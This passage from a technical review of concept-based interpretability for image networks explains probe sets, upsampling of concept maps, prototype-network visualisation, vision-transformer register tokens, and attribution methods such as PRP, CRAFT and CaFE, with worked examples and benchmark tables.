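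Evidence that criticisms help people is limited. According to *SAMOSA* (2025), participants in Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's pilot study classified images most accurately when they saw both prototypes and criticisms. They were learning image categories, not working out what a unit in a network detects. Criticisms are therefore reasonable to try in concept pictures, but the study doesn't show that they help there.

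### What the probe set leaves out

Researchers also call the pool the *probe set*. Bağcı and colleagues state that the choice of this dataset defines which concepts their method can extract, and no way of sampling the pool can recover something absent from it.

Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on microscope images of tissue. For each feature, they show pathologists the ten strongest patches from a probe set of 10,000 normal and 10,000 tumour patches. They count a feature as active only if it is above zero somewhere in the probe set. Only 74 features ever fired over the 7.7 million patches of the training data, and the others have no prototypes.

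Five of the 74 features corresponded to image faults rather than tissue. Features for out-of-focus areas and tissue borders were also among the ten that contributed most to one classifier's predictions. Sun and colleagues could recognise them because the probe set contained blurred and badly cut patches. Removing those patches would have hidden the problem.

A gap in the dataset is harder to notice when the concept fires on something similar. Chen and colleagues trained axes on objects that were scarce or missing in the scene photographs they later searched. The top images for "umbrella" included tents, and those for "bench" included slats and wood textures. They knew what each axis was supposed to mean, but a viewer labeling an unnamed concept from the same umbrella pictures would have written down "tent". Repeating the search on a second dataset from a different source is an easy check.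 If the label changes, it is not yet reliable.

Drawing prototypes from the training set, as Akpudo and colleagues do, ensures that the pool contains the images the network learned from. It also displays training images, which is a much greater concern for medical scans or pictures of private homes than for public photographs of birds. Criticisms and the top images of narrow features tend to be unusual, which may make them the easiest to trace to a person. Developers with private data can search a public collection instead, or restrict the pool to images whose subjects have agreed to publication. A concept found only in the private data will then have weak prototypes or, like the umbrellas, misleading ones.

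## Placing the concept map on the image by upsampling

A concept map has far fewer cells than a photograph has pixels, so a researcher has to enlarge, or *upsample*, each prototype image's map before laying it over the image. This requires choosing how to fill in the values between cells and which point of the image each cell's value belongs to. Both choices are purely geometric and don't depend on which pixels the network used to compute a cell, so a smooth and plausible heatmap can lie over the wrong part of the photograph.

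### Filling in the values between cells

The last layers of many convolutional networks reduce a 224 × 224 pixel image to a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell corresponds to a 32 × 32 pixel square, so the concept map has 49 values for 50,176 pixels. Interpolation estimates the missing values from nearby cells but adds no information about the image.

*Nearest-neighbour* interpolation gives each pixel the value of the closest cell, so each cell appears as a flat square. *Bilinear* interpolation averages the four closest cells, weighting closer ones more, so the values change gradually between cell centres. *Bicubic* interpolation fits smooth curves through the 16 closest cells.

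In row 2 of map A, the choice of interpolation moves the right edge of the thresholded region by about 17 pixels. The row's cells hold 0, 8, 5 and 0, and each is 56 pixels wide, so their centres lie 28, 84, 140 and 196 pixels from the left edge of the image. A threshold at half the maximum keeps values above 4. With bilinear interpolation, the value rises from 0 at pixel 28 to 8 at pixel 84, passing 4 at pixel 56. It then falls from 5 at pixel 140 to 0 at pixel 196, passing 4 at about pixel 151, so the region runs from pixel 56 to about pixel 151. Nearest-neighbour interpolation keeps both cells whole, from pixel 56 to pixel 168.

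A common form of bicubic interpolation puts the edges at 55 and 152, almost where bilinear interpolation does, but it overshoots. Next to the strongest cell, the value reaches about 8.2, higher than any cell in the map. Near the left edge of the image, it drops to about −0.6, although an NMF factor or an autoencoder feature cannot be negative. Software that rescales the map after enlarging it will use these overshot values as the ends of its colour scale.

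### Anchoring the cells

The calculation above places each value at the centre of its square. Some software instead stretches the grid until the centres of the corner cells lie on the corners of the image. The four columns of map A then lie at pixels 0, 74.7, 149.3 and 224. The value climbs from 0 to 8 over 74.7 pixels, so it passes 4 near pixel 37, which becomes the left edge of the mask, and the right edge moves to 164. The mask from the same four values is 127 pixels wide instead of 95.

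A researcher can also place each value at the centre of the cell's receptive field, which depends on how the network shrinks the image. VGG networks halve the grid by taking the maximum over blocks of 2 × 2 cells. Each new cell sits in the middle of its block, so after five halvings the receptive-field centres match the centres of the 32-pixel squares. ResNets halve the grid with filters of odd width that move two cells at a time. Counting from 0, new cell k is centred on old cell 2k, so after five halvings cell k is centred on pixel 32k. The first cell's receptive field is therefore centred on the corner of the image, and every centre lies 16 pixels above and to the left of the middle of its square. If map A came from a network with this half-cell shift, its mask would run from pixel 28 to pixel 123.

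| Interpolation and anchoring | Left edge | Right edge | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, centres of squares | 56 | 168 | 112 |
| Bilinear, centres of squares | 56 | 151 | 95 |
| Bicubic, centres of squares | 55 | 152 | 97 |
| Bilinear, grid corners on image corners | 37 | 164 | 127 |
| Bilinear, half a cell up and to the left | 28 | 123 | 95 |

The other two anchorings move a value by at most half a cell from the centre of its square, which is 16 pixels on a 7 × 7 grid and 8 pixels on the 14 × 14 grid of a vision transformer. This shift hardly matters for a dog that fills the frame, but it can move the highlight off a bird's beak.

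### How ProtoPNet draws a patch

Prototype networks depend heavily on upsampling, because their explanations consist of image patches. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which classifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs. The network turns a 224-pixel image into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors. It also learns ten prototypical parts for each species, each a vector of the same length as a cell's. For every cell it computes the squared distance d to the part and converts it into a similarity:

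similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

ε is a small positive number that keeps the result finite when d is zero. The 49 similarities form a *similarity map*, which serves as a concept map, and the largest similarity is the part's score. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 for a part that represents that species' head and 1.447 for one that represents the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

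During training, ProtoPNet replaces each part with the closest cell vector from a training image of the same species, so each part comes from one photograph. To show the part, the program runs that photograph through the network, enlarges the similarity map to the size of the image, and draws the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel at or above the 95th percentile of the enlarged map's values. It marks the matching patch in a new photograph in a similar way.

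The top 5% of a 224 × 224 image is about 2,500 pixels, or two and a half cells. If those pixels form one round spot, the rectangle is about 57 pixels on a side. If they form two spots at opposite ends of the bird, the rectangle also includes the pixels between them, even where the similarity is low. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) point out this weakness. They also object to ProtoPNet's bicubic interpolation, because its fine gradations lead non-experts to believe that the method measured the importance of every pixel.

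### Pixels outside the box

Their main objection concerns the receptive field. In most of the architectures used in earlier prototype networks, a cell's receptive field covers the whole image on average, and the smallest, in a VGG19, covers about 70%. The similarity at a cell can therefore depend on any pixel, even though the box covers only a small part of the image. Carmichael and colleagues conclude that these networks match whole images rather than parts of birds.

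That conclusion is too strong. A receptive field only limits which pixels can matter, and the effective receptive field is a fraction of it. Experiments are needed to measure how much a real network depends on pixels outside the box.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, ran such an experiment on a standard set of photographs of 200 bird species. For each test image, they drew the box for the highest-scoring prototypical part, using the 90th percentile instead of ProtoPNet's 95th. They then changed only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, each in the direction that lowered the part's score most. If the box contained everything the score depended on, these changes would not affect the score.

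Two of their measures describe the damage. *Location change* compares the boxes that the same procedure draws before and after the modification. It is 1 minus the average, over the test images, of the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. *Activation change* is the fraction of its original score that the part loses, averaged over the same images. Both are 0 when nothing outside the box affects the part's location or score.

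The table gives the results for ProtoPNet and three networks that build on it. All four use a ResNet34 as their backbone.

| Network | Location change | Activation change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |

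If every box kept its size and slid sideways by the same fraction of its width, a location change of 24% would correspond to a shift of about 14%, or 11 pixels for a box 80 pixels wide. The 24% is an average, so it could also come from most boxes staying put and a few jumping to another part of the photograph.

The activation changes are hard to compare between networks because they depend on the similarity formula. Suppose the changed pixels increase a cell's squared distance from the part from 0.1 to 0.2. ProtoPNet's similarity falls from about 2.4 to 1.8, a loss of 25%. TesNet instead projects the cell's vector onto the part. If both vectors have length 1, the same change lowers the projection from 0.95 to 0.90, a loss of about 5%. Sacha and colleagues suggest that TesNet's similarity function is the main reason for its robustness. Some of that robustness may therefore come from the scale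 of the similarity scores. Consistent with this, the gap in location change, 16% against 24%, is much narrower than the gap in activation change.

The benchmark searches for the most harmful change, so it shows that a score can depend on the surroundings but doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary photographs. The dependence is still a serious problem for interpreting a single picture, because a viewer who sees a box around a bird's head will assume that the background could change without affecting the match, which is false for ProtoPNet.

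### How attention moves information between patches

A vision transformer's receptive field is no help in placing a concept, because it covers the whole image from the first attention layer onwards. In each such layer, patch i receives a new vector:

new x_i = x_i + a_i1 · V x_1 + a_i2 · V x_2 + … + a_in · V x_n

V is a learned matrix that extracts the information each patch passes on. The weights a_ij add up to 1 for each patch i, and a_ij is large when a vector computed from patch i (its query) matches one computed from patch j (its key). Real layers run several copies of this step in parallel and then process each patch separately.

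Suppose a patch showing spilled pills passes on 10 units of some concept and the other patches pass on none. A patch of bare floor that gives the pill patch a weight of 0.4 gains 4 units of the concept. Upsampling then places those 4 units on the floor, so a feature like "Despair" can highlight the wrong part of a photograph. The term x_i works against this by carrying forward each patch's own content, which helps explain why most of the features that Han and colleagues inspected still fired near their evidence.

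### High-norm tokens and stray hot spots

Large vision transformers can also produce bright spots in empty background. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) measured the *norm*, or length, of DINOv2's output patch vectors. Most had a norm between 0 and 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150, which is about six patches in a 224-pixel image with 14-pixel patches. These outliers were roughly ten times as long as the others and tended to occur where a patch looked much like its neighbours, as in a uniform background.

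Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single patch vectors to find out what the outliers contain. The models recovered the patch's position in the grid 41.7% of the time from an ordinary vector and 22.8% of the time from an outlier. Outliers were much better for classifying the whole image. A classifier recognised the type of aircraft in 79.1% of images from a single outlier, compared with 17.1% from a single ordinary vector. Darcet and colleagues infer that the network learns to reuse uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

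Patch vectors with large norms distort any concept map whose values grow with the norm. Suppose a patch on a bird has a norm of 50 and a cosine of 0.5 with a concept direction, so its dot product is 25. A patch of sky with a norm of 500 and a cosine of 0.12 has a dot product of 60. After rescaling, the sky is at 1 and the bird at 0.42, so a threshold of 0.5 removes the bird from the mask.

Darcet and colleagues remedy this by training the model with a few extra tokens, called *registers*, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The network can store global information in the registers, which the program discards at the output. The outliers disappeared from all three kinds of model they retrained. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, though they used four. Registers mostly helped in later uses. On one photo collection, a method that finds objects without labels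 scored 55.4 using DINOv2's features with registers, up from 35.3 without them. With OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the score fell from 38.8 to 37.1.

Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a way to avoid this by editing the activations of the neurons that create the outliers while the model runs.

You cannot tell from a model's size alone whether it needs the remedy. Darcet and colleagues found outliers only in the three largest of six DINOv2 models, but Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, found them in small models too, including the small version of DeiT3, a transformer trained on labelled images. They also found that in one large DINOv2 model the *attention map*, which shows how strongly the class token attends to each patch, has bright artefacts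 at patches whose vectors have an ordinary length. A stray spot in an attention map therefore does not prove that concept maps from the same model contain one. Drawing the vector lengths as a heatmap is a quick and direct check.

Registers give global information a place outside the image, but they do not stop attention from moving information between patches with visible content.

### Training a network to keep its concepts local

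The remedies so far do not tighten the link between a cell and its pixels. Sacha and colleagues tighten it during training with two additions to prototype networks. Their *alignment loss* passes each image through the network twice. The first pass gives the similarity map of a randomly chosen part of the correct class. Before the second pass, the program blacks out everything except the 10% of pixels where that map is highest, and the loss penalises any difference between the two maps. This lengthens training by about 40%. *Masking augmentation* adds almost no training time. It picks half of the training images at random and covers one to six rectangles in each with grey or noise, so that the network learns to work with partly hidden images.

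For ProtoPNet, the additions had these effects on the benchmark:

| Training | Location change | Activation change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| Masking augmentation | 16.7% | 5.0% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Alignment loss | 18.3% | 2.9% | about 73% | 66.5% |
| Both | 8.5% | 1.7% | 76.5% | 74.0% |

The combination works best and doesn't change accuracy on unmodified images. How much each addition helps depends on the data and the network. On car photographs, masking augmentation alone left ProtoPNet's location change at about 35%, while the combination cut it to 12.5%. ProtoPool's location change on the bird images barely fell, from 31.8% to 30.0%.

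### Restricting the receptive field

Carmichael and colleagues guarantee that each cell draws on only part of the image, rather than training the network to favor this. Their network, PixPNet, does so by taking its vectors from an earlier layer. An algorithm computes each cell's exact receptive field, and the heatmap shows the cell's similarity across that whole field. Where fields overlap, each pixel keeps the largest value.

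For map A, suppose each cell's receptive field is 112 pixels wide, twice the width of its square. In row 2, the cell with value 8 then covers pixels 28 to 140, and the cell with value 5 covers pixels 84 to 196. The mask at half the maximum runs from 28 to 196, so it is 168 pixels wide, compared with 95 with bilinear interpolation. This mask is less precise, but no pixel outside a cell's painted field can have affected that cell's value.

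Smaller receptive fields give tighter pictures but lower accuracy. The table compares four versions of PixPNet, all on the bird photographs. The last two columns give the share of pixels that must be restored before the part regains its original score, in a test that starts with random noise and restores the real image's pixels in the order of the heatmap.

| Backbone and layer | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Pixels needed, PixPNet's heatmap | Pixels needed, upsampled heatmap |
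|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG16, fourth pooling layer | 15.7% | 76.4% | 7.0% | 35.5% |
| VGG16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |

PixPNet's heatmap has an advantage in this test because it ranks the best cell's entire receptive field first, and the score must recover once those pixels are restored. The poor results for upsampling are more informative. For the VGG13, the upsampled heatmap seems to mark one small patch, but the score returned only after 84% of the image was restored, even though no cell could use more than a modest part of the image. Upsampling had ranked some of the pixels that mattered near the bottom.

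The guarantee becomes less useful as the receptive field grows. A heatmap that covers 70% of a photograph is correct but gives the viewer very little information. The most accurate PixPNet, with 81.8% accuracy, has an average receptive field of 100%, so its heatmaps cannot single out any part of the bird. This approach does not work for vision transformers unless their designers restrict attention.

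### Concept models with spatial grounding

Similar fixes exist for *concept bottleneck models*, which first score a list of named concepts and then classify the image from those scores alone. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cuts each image into patches and uses CLIP to identify which concepts match each patch. CLIP processes each patch separately, so the surroundings cannot affect the match. A loss term then encourages the model to base each concept's score on the patches that match that concept.

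*Catch Your Concepts* (Wan, Wang et al., 2025) multiplies each concept map by a bell-shaped mask centred on its strongest cell, and shrinks the mask during training. Accuracy on the bird photographs is only slightly lower, at 76.1% compared with 76.7% for an ordinary ResNet. But the method applies the mask after the network has computed the cells' vectors, which can still depend on distant pixels. The mask makes the maps compact, so their compactness is not evidence that they are in the right place.

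Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, build concepts into a version of CLIP that serves many tasks. They add a small layer that averages the vectors of patches that look alike, then train a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on the individual patch vectors. About 12 features are active on any one patch. Each feature's values on the 14 × 14 grid form its concept map, so no attribution step is necessary.

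To measure *locality*, Wittenmayer and colleagues use images in which people have outlined objects and surfaces. For each outlined region, they find the concept whose active area overlaps it best, then average these overlaps. On COCO-Stuff, a large collection of everyday scenes, CFM scored 44.5. Two earlier concept models describe only the whole image, so Wittenmayer and colleagues used an attribution method to obtain maps for them. These maps scored 17.9 and 20.0.

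The gap is large, but the comparison changes both the concepts and the drawing method, so it does not show that upsampling beats attribution for the same concept. The locality measure can also use a different concept for every image, which gives a model with more active concepts more chances of a good match. In the paper's tests of other designs, replacing CFM's autoencoder with a simpler type raised locality on COCO-Stuff from 44.3 to 47.4 but lowered consistency, which requires one concept to match the same kind of region in all images, from 13.2 to 2.3. CFM's advantage in consistency over the two earlier models, 13.1 against 5.7 and 7.9, is therefore the better evidence that its maps are useful.

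Wittenmayer and colleagues also tried a learned upsampler called AnyUp, which enlarges the concept maps and gives them sharper outlines. In a task that assigns a label to every pixel, it raised the average score only from 41.3, with bilinear interpolation of the finished predictions, to 41.9. The quality of the patch vectors mattered far more. Removing the layer that averages similar patches lowered the score in a closely related test from 41.4 to 28.3.

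That layer mixes information between patches, which improves agreement with the outlines people drew. A patch on one side of a lawn can therefore get part of its "grass" value from patches on the other side. CFM's heatmaps are good evidence of where the grass is in the photograph, but weaker evidence of which pixels produced any one patch's value.

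## Tracing the concept score back to pixels

An upsampled concept map shows where a concept is active, but the pixels that activated it may lie elsewhere. To find those pixels, researchers treat the concept score as if it were the network's output and calculate how much each pixel contributed to it, which produces an *attribution map*.

Researchers first used attribution maps to explain class predictions, such as why a network classified an image as a shovel. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports that these maps helped people detect simple biases but were of little use in complex cases. One of his hypotheses is that the maps show which parts of an image a model uses but not what it detects there. Tracing a concept score back to pixels partly addresses this, because the concept's prototype images suggest what the model detects and the attribution map shows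 where.

### Which number to trace

Attribution explains a single number, but a concept map has h × w of them, so the map must first be reduced to one. In map A, tracing the maximum identifies the pixels that contribute to the cell with value 8. Tracing the mean identifies the pixels that contribute to any of the four active cells, including the weak one with value 2. A researcher can also trace the concept's contribution to a class output, which weights each cell by its effect on the prediction.

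*FaCT* (2025) compares maps of a concept's activation with maps of its contribution to the class output. It uses a network that computes a separate matrix for each image and multiplies the pixels by it, so the pixels' contributions to a concept add up exactly to its activation. The two kinds of map looked the same.

The choice of target mattered more in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), which applied nine attribution methods to concepts in transformers. It compared the usual target, one concept vector for the whole dataset, with a target derived from the tokens in each image where the concept is strongest. With the vision version of Llama 3.2 and the COCO photographs, maps made with the image-specific target agreed with human annotations at least as well as maps made with the usual one for all nine methods. Researchers should therefore report which target they used for each map.

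### Ways of dividing the score among pixels

The *gradient* is the rate at which the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. Many methods multiply it by the pixel's value. *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient as a blank image gradually changes into the actual one, then multiplies that average by the pixel's value. *Occlusion* covers part of the image and records how far the score drops.

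These methods can disagree even in a tiny example. Suppose a score depends on two patches, p and q, each of which is 1 when its content is visible and 0 when it is blank. One concept needs both patches, so its score is max(0, p + q − 1). For another concept either patch is enough, so its score is min(1, p + q). With both patches visible, both scores are 1, and the methods assign these amounts to p and q:

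| Method | Both patches needed | Either patch enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or gradient times input | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Occluding one patch at a time | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

When either patch is enough, the gradient and single-patch occlusion assign no importance to either one, even though removing both would reduce the score to zero. Integrated gradients credits both patches, but it gives the same result for both concepts. The results are all calculated correctly, but they differ because the methods measure different things.

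*Relevance propagation* starts from the score and divides it among the units of the previous layer, then the layer before that, and so on back to the pixels. In the basic rule, each unit's share is proportional to its contribution. If three inputs contribute 6, 2 and −4 to a unit with value 4, they receive 6, 2 and −4. A common variant counts only positive contributions, so the same inputs receive 3, 1 and 0. The total is still 4, but pixels that lowered the score no longer appear in the map.

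### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers can use deletion and insertion tests to check which map is right for a given network. In a *deletion test*, they remove the pixels that the map ranks highest, a few at a time, and run the network again after each step. If the ranking is good, the concept score falls quickly. An *insertion test* starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good ranking restores the score quickly. Researchers usually summarize each test by the area under the score curve, where a low area is good for deletion and a high one for insertion.

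Take an image with four patches, showing spilled pills, a frowning face, floor and wall. Suppose that a feature fires on the floor patch, but only if the pills and the face are both visible. An attribution map ranks the patches as pills, face, floor, wall, and the concept map ranks them as floor, wall, pills, face. The score after each step, as a fraction of the original, is:

| Test and ranking | Start | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | Area |
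|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, attribution map | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Deletion, concept map | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Insertion, attribution map | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Insertion, concept map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |

Both tests favour the attribution map here, but they don't always agree. Deletion tests whether the top-ranked pixels are necessary, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient. Running both reveals redundancy in the image. If the image contained two piles of pills and either was enough for the full score, deleting the first pile would leave the score unchanged, while inserting it alone would raise the score as much as inserting both.

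An insertion curve can also rise above the original score. Kim and colleagues saw this when they restored the concepts of one layer and measured a concept in a later layer. With only the helpful concepts restored, the later concept was stronger than in the intact network. It returned to its normal level once they also restored the concepts that suppressed it.

The main weakness of both tests is that they use unnatural images. A photograph with a grey hole in it is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the score may fall because of the hole rather than the loss of what was there. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) therefore stops after deleting 2% of the image. Stopping early doesn't solve the problem for insertion, since most of the image is blank for most of the test. The blank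 areas affect every ranking, so a comparison between two rankings is more trustworthy than the level of either curve.

### CRAFT: tracing through a factorisation

Attribution is straightforward for a channel or a sparse-autoencoder feature, because backpropagation can calculate the gradient. CRAFT's concepts are harder to trace, because their values come from solving an optimisation problem. Fel and colleagues trace them in four steps.

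1. Run enlarged crops of the images through the network. In a convolutional network, average each crop's feature map over its cells, which leaves one activation vector per crop. Stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix A.

2. Factorise A ≈ U Wᵀ with no negative numbers in U or W. The columns of W are the concept directions, of which Fel and colleagues use 25, and U holds the amount of each concept in each crop.

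3. For a new image, calculate the average activation vector a in the same way. Keep W fixed and find the amounts u that minimise ½‖a − W u‖², with no amount below zero. This is a *non-negative least squares* problem, and unlike the full factorisation it is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

4. For each concept, trace its amount back to the pixels of the image.

ICE doesn't need the fourth step because it factorises individual cells, so each concept already has a concept map that a researcher can upsample. CRAFT averages over the cells before factorising, so an image has only one number per concept and no grid to upsample. The location therefore has to come from attribution.

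To use gradients, CRAFT has to calculate how the amounts u change when the activations a change. A shortcut is to multiply the activations by a matrix called the *pseudo-inverse* of W, which turns them directly into amounts, but this can produce negative amounts, which CRAFT doesn't allow.

In the earlier two-channel example, the concept directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1). If the image's average activation vector is (2, 3), the pseudo-inverse solves the equations exactly, with −1 of the first concept and 3 of the second. Non-negative least squares instead gives 0 of the first and 2.5 of the second, which leaves a small remainder of (−0.5, 0.5).

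| | Pseudo-inverse | Non-negative least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of the first concept | −1 | 0 |
| Amount of the second concept | 3 | 2.5 |
| Effect of channels 1 and 2 on the first concept | 1 and −1 | 0 and 0 |
| Effect of channels 1 and 2 on the second concept | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

With the pseudo-inverse, the map for the first concept would highlight pixels although the image does not contain that concept. The map for the second would leave out the pixels that drive channel 1, even though those pixels supply half of the evidence.

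The correct effects in the last column follow from the fact that, whenever a concept is present, the remainder a − W u has no component along that concept's direction. Otherwise, a different amount of the concept would fit better. For the second concept, this means a₁ + a₂ − 2u₂ = 0, so if a₁ rises slightly, u₂ must rise by half as much. The first concept stays at zero under small changes, so its effects are zero.

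For 25 concepts, Fel and colleagues collect all such conditions into one function F that equals zero at the solution. F also involves a multiplier ū for each concept, which measures how strongly the fit would push that concept below zero if it could. The *implicit function theorem* then gives

∂(u, ū)/∂a = −(∂F/∂(u, ū))⁻¹ · ∂F/∂a

as long as the inverse exists. Multiplying the part for u by the ordinary gradient of a with respect to the pixels gives the effect of each pixel on each concept, without differentiating through the many iterations of the solver. The usual software for NMF does not calculate the multipliers, so Fel and colleagues wrote their own solver.

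Implicit differentiation is necessary only for methods that use gradients. With occlusion, a researcher covers part of the image, solves the least-squares problem again and records the new amounts.

CRAFT leaves the choice of attribution method open, and the choice affects how accurately the map can locate the evidence. For its main chainsaw example, the paper uses Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of a feature map by their average gradients, adds them up and upsamples the result. The upsampling can misplace the evidence, as it can in any upsampled concept map. Only a method that traces the score all the way back to the pixels avoids this. Still, the maps seem to have some practical value, because people did better with them than with the concept images alone in two of the three tasks in CRAFT's user study.

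### Prototype relevance propagation

Prototype networks usually show a prototypical part by enlarging its similarity map. In *This looks more like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) instead used *prototypical relevance propagation* (PRP), which traces the part's similarity score back to the input.

PRP assigns the whole score to the cell with the highest similarity, because ProtoPNet uses only the maximum. It then divides the score among the cell's 128 channels. Channel c gets a share proportional to 1 / (d_c + ε), where d_c is the squared difference between the cell and the part in that channel, and ε is a small constant. Relevance propagation then carries these shares down to the pixels, using only positive contributions.

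With three channels and squared differences of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, the total distance is 0.14 and ProtoPNet's similarity is about 2.10. The channels receive about 1.54, 0.39 and 0.17 of this score, so the closest match gets the most. Under this rule, a channel where the cell and the part are both near zero also counts as an excellent match. It can receive a large share of the score even though the feature is absent from both vectors.

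Gautam and colleagues tested the pictures on a network with a known flaw. They trained ProtoPNet to sort traffic signs into five classes and pasted a yellow square, like a sticky note, onto every stop sign in the training set. The network recognised all the stop signs with the square but only about 6% of those without it, so it had learned to rely on the square.

ProtoPNet's own heatmaps did not show this clearly. None of the ten prototypical parts for stop signs was plainly on the square, though parts 6 and 8 came close. Removing those two seemed to fix the flaw, cutting accuracy on the marked signs from 100% to 21.6%. But when Gautam and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which weights the remaining parts, accuracy on marked signs rose back to 88.8%, while accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2%. The other eight parts must therefore also have carried information about the square.

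PRP maps show this directly. In a second network, trained with the square on half of the stop signs, ProtoPNet's heatmaps for a test image highlighted broad areas near the square. The PRP maps highlighted the square itself for all ten parts, strongly for seven and weakly for three. One part's map also marked the letters "ST" on the sign, so two separate areas contributed to a single cell's score. These maps come from one image, but the retraining experiment in the first network supports the same conclusion without relying on heatmaps.

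### Upsampling against attribution in ProtoPNet and ProtoTree

Xu-Darme and colleagues extended the comparison to ProtoTree, which uses prototypical parts to choose a path through a decision tree. They trained both networks on photographs of birds and cars. ProtoTree usually makes its pictures by keeping only the highest cell of the similarity map and then enlarging it.

They compared upsampling with PRP and with *SmoothGrad*, which averages gradients over several copies of the image with random noise added. They used ten copies, multiplied the gradient by the input, and blurred the result slightly to remove isolated bright pixels. PRP and SmoothGrad both explain the similarity at the best-matching cell.

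In the deletion test, they masked the top-ranked pixels in steps of 0.1% up to 2% of the image, about 1,000 pixels. They multiplied the area under the curve by 10,000. Lower scores are better, and a score of 200 means the similarity did not fall at all. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the training images that supply the prototypical parts, and the second is for matching patches in test images.

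| Network and data | Upsampling | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG19, cropped birds | 82 / 148 | 74 / 136 | 77 / 139 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50, cropped birds | 78 / 142 | 74 / 132 | 62 / 121 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50, cars | 91 / 176 | 68 / 141 | 61 / 136 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet50, birds | 196 / 190 | 181 / 164 | 153 / 130 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet50, cars | 192 / 181 | 175 / 168 | 150 / 142 |

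Upsampling has the worst score in every comparison. For ProtoTree's parts on the bird data, a score of 196 means that on average 98% of the similarity remained, so the highlighted pixels hardly mattered. The differences are smaller for ProtoPNet on birds. Xu-Darme and colleagues attribute this to the cropped photographs, in which the bird fills so much of the picture that even a random guess often hits it.

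They also checked whether the top 2% of pixels lay on the bird, using outlines that come with the photographs. A picture counted as background if less than 5% of its highlighted pixels were on the bird. The table gives the share of prototypical parts that seemed to show background:

| Network | Upsampling | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet50 | 35.4% | 8.7% | 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG19 | 15.4% | 11.35% | 10.0% |
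| ProtoPNet, ResNet50 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

With upsampling, more than a third of ProtoTree's parts seemed to depend on branches and sky, as did 51.9% of the matching patches in test images. With PRP, only one part did. Upsampling therefore made ProtoTree look biased when it probably was not, whereas in the traffic-sign experiment it hid a real bias.

The 0.5% is weaker evidence for ProtoTree than it looks, partly because about 50 highlighted pixels on the bird are enough to pass the check. If the similarity fell steadily, PRP's deletion score of 153 also means that about half of it remained after the top 2% of pixels were deleted. Xu-Darme and colleagues had to delete around 7% of the image to bring the similarity below a fifth of its original value. Much of the score therefore depends on pixels outside the highlighted patch, some of which could be background. It is safe to conclude only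 that the strongest evidence for nearly every part includes some of the bird.

Later work has adopted PRP because of these results. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to visualize several prototype networks, two of which, ProtoPool and PIPNet, originally relied on upsampling.

### CaFE: which patches drive a feature

In a vision transformer, any patch can influence any other, so tracing is the natural way to find the evidence for an autoencoder feature. Han and colleagues, who call their method Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14 using 500 million ImageNet patches.

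For a given feature and image, CaFE starts from the feature's value at a token where the feature fires. It propagates relevance from there back through the autoencoder's encoder and the transformer's layers to the input patches, giving each patch a score. In the attention layers it uses AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation that divides relevance along the connections between patches.

The method changes how a person would label some features. For "Despair", the concept map peaks on the floor, while CaFE marks the spilled pills. Another feature seemed to detect open mouths, but tracing showed that it also depends on the eyes and nose, so it detects roaring faces. In a 2026 follow-up by the same group, Kim and colleagues describe a feature in layer 22 whose strongest patches seem arbitrary. They named it "Three" because tracing led to three round objects in one image, two dogs and a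 person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third.

Han and colleagues checked the rankings with insertion tests. Patches chosen by CaFE restored a feature's value faster than patches chosen by their activation, in layers throughout the network. AttnLRP did better than integrated gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP. Results also improved slightly for features that already fired in the right place.

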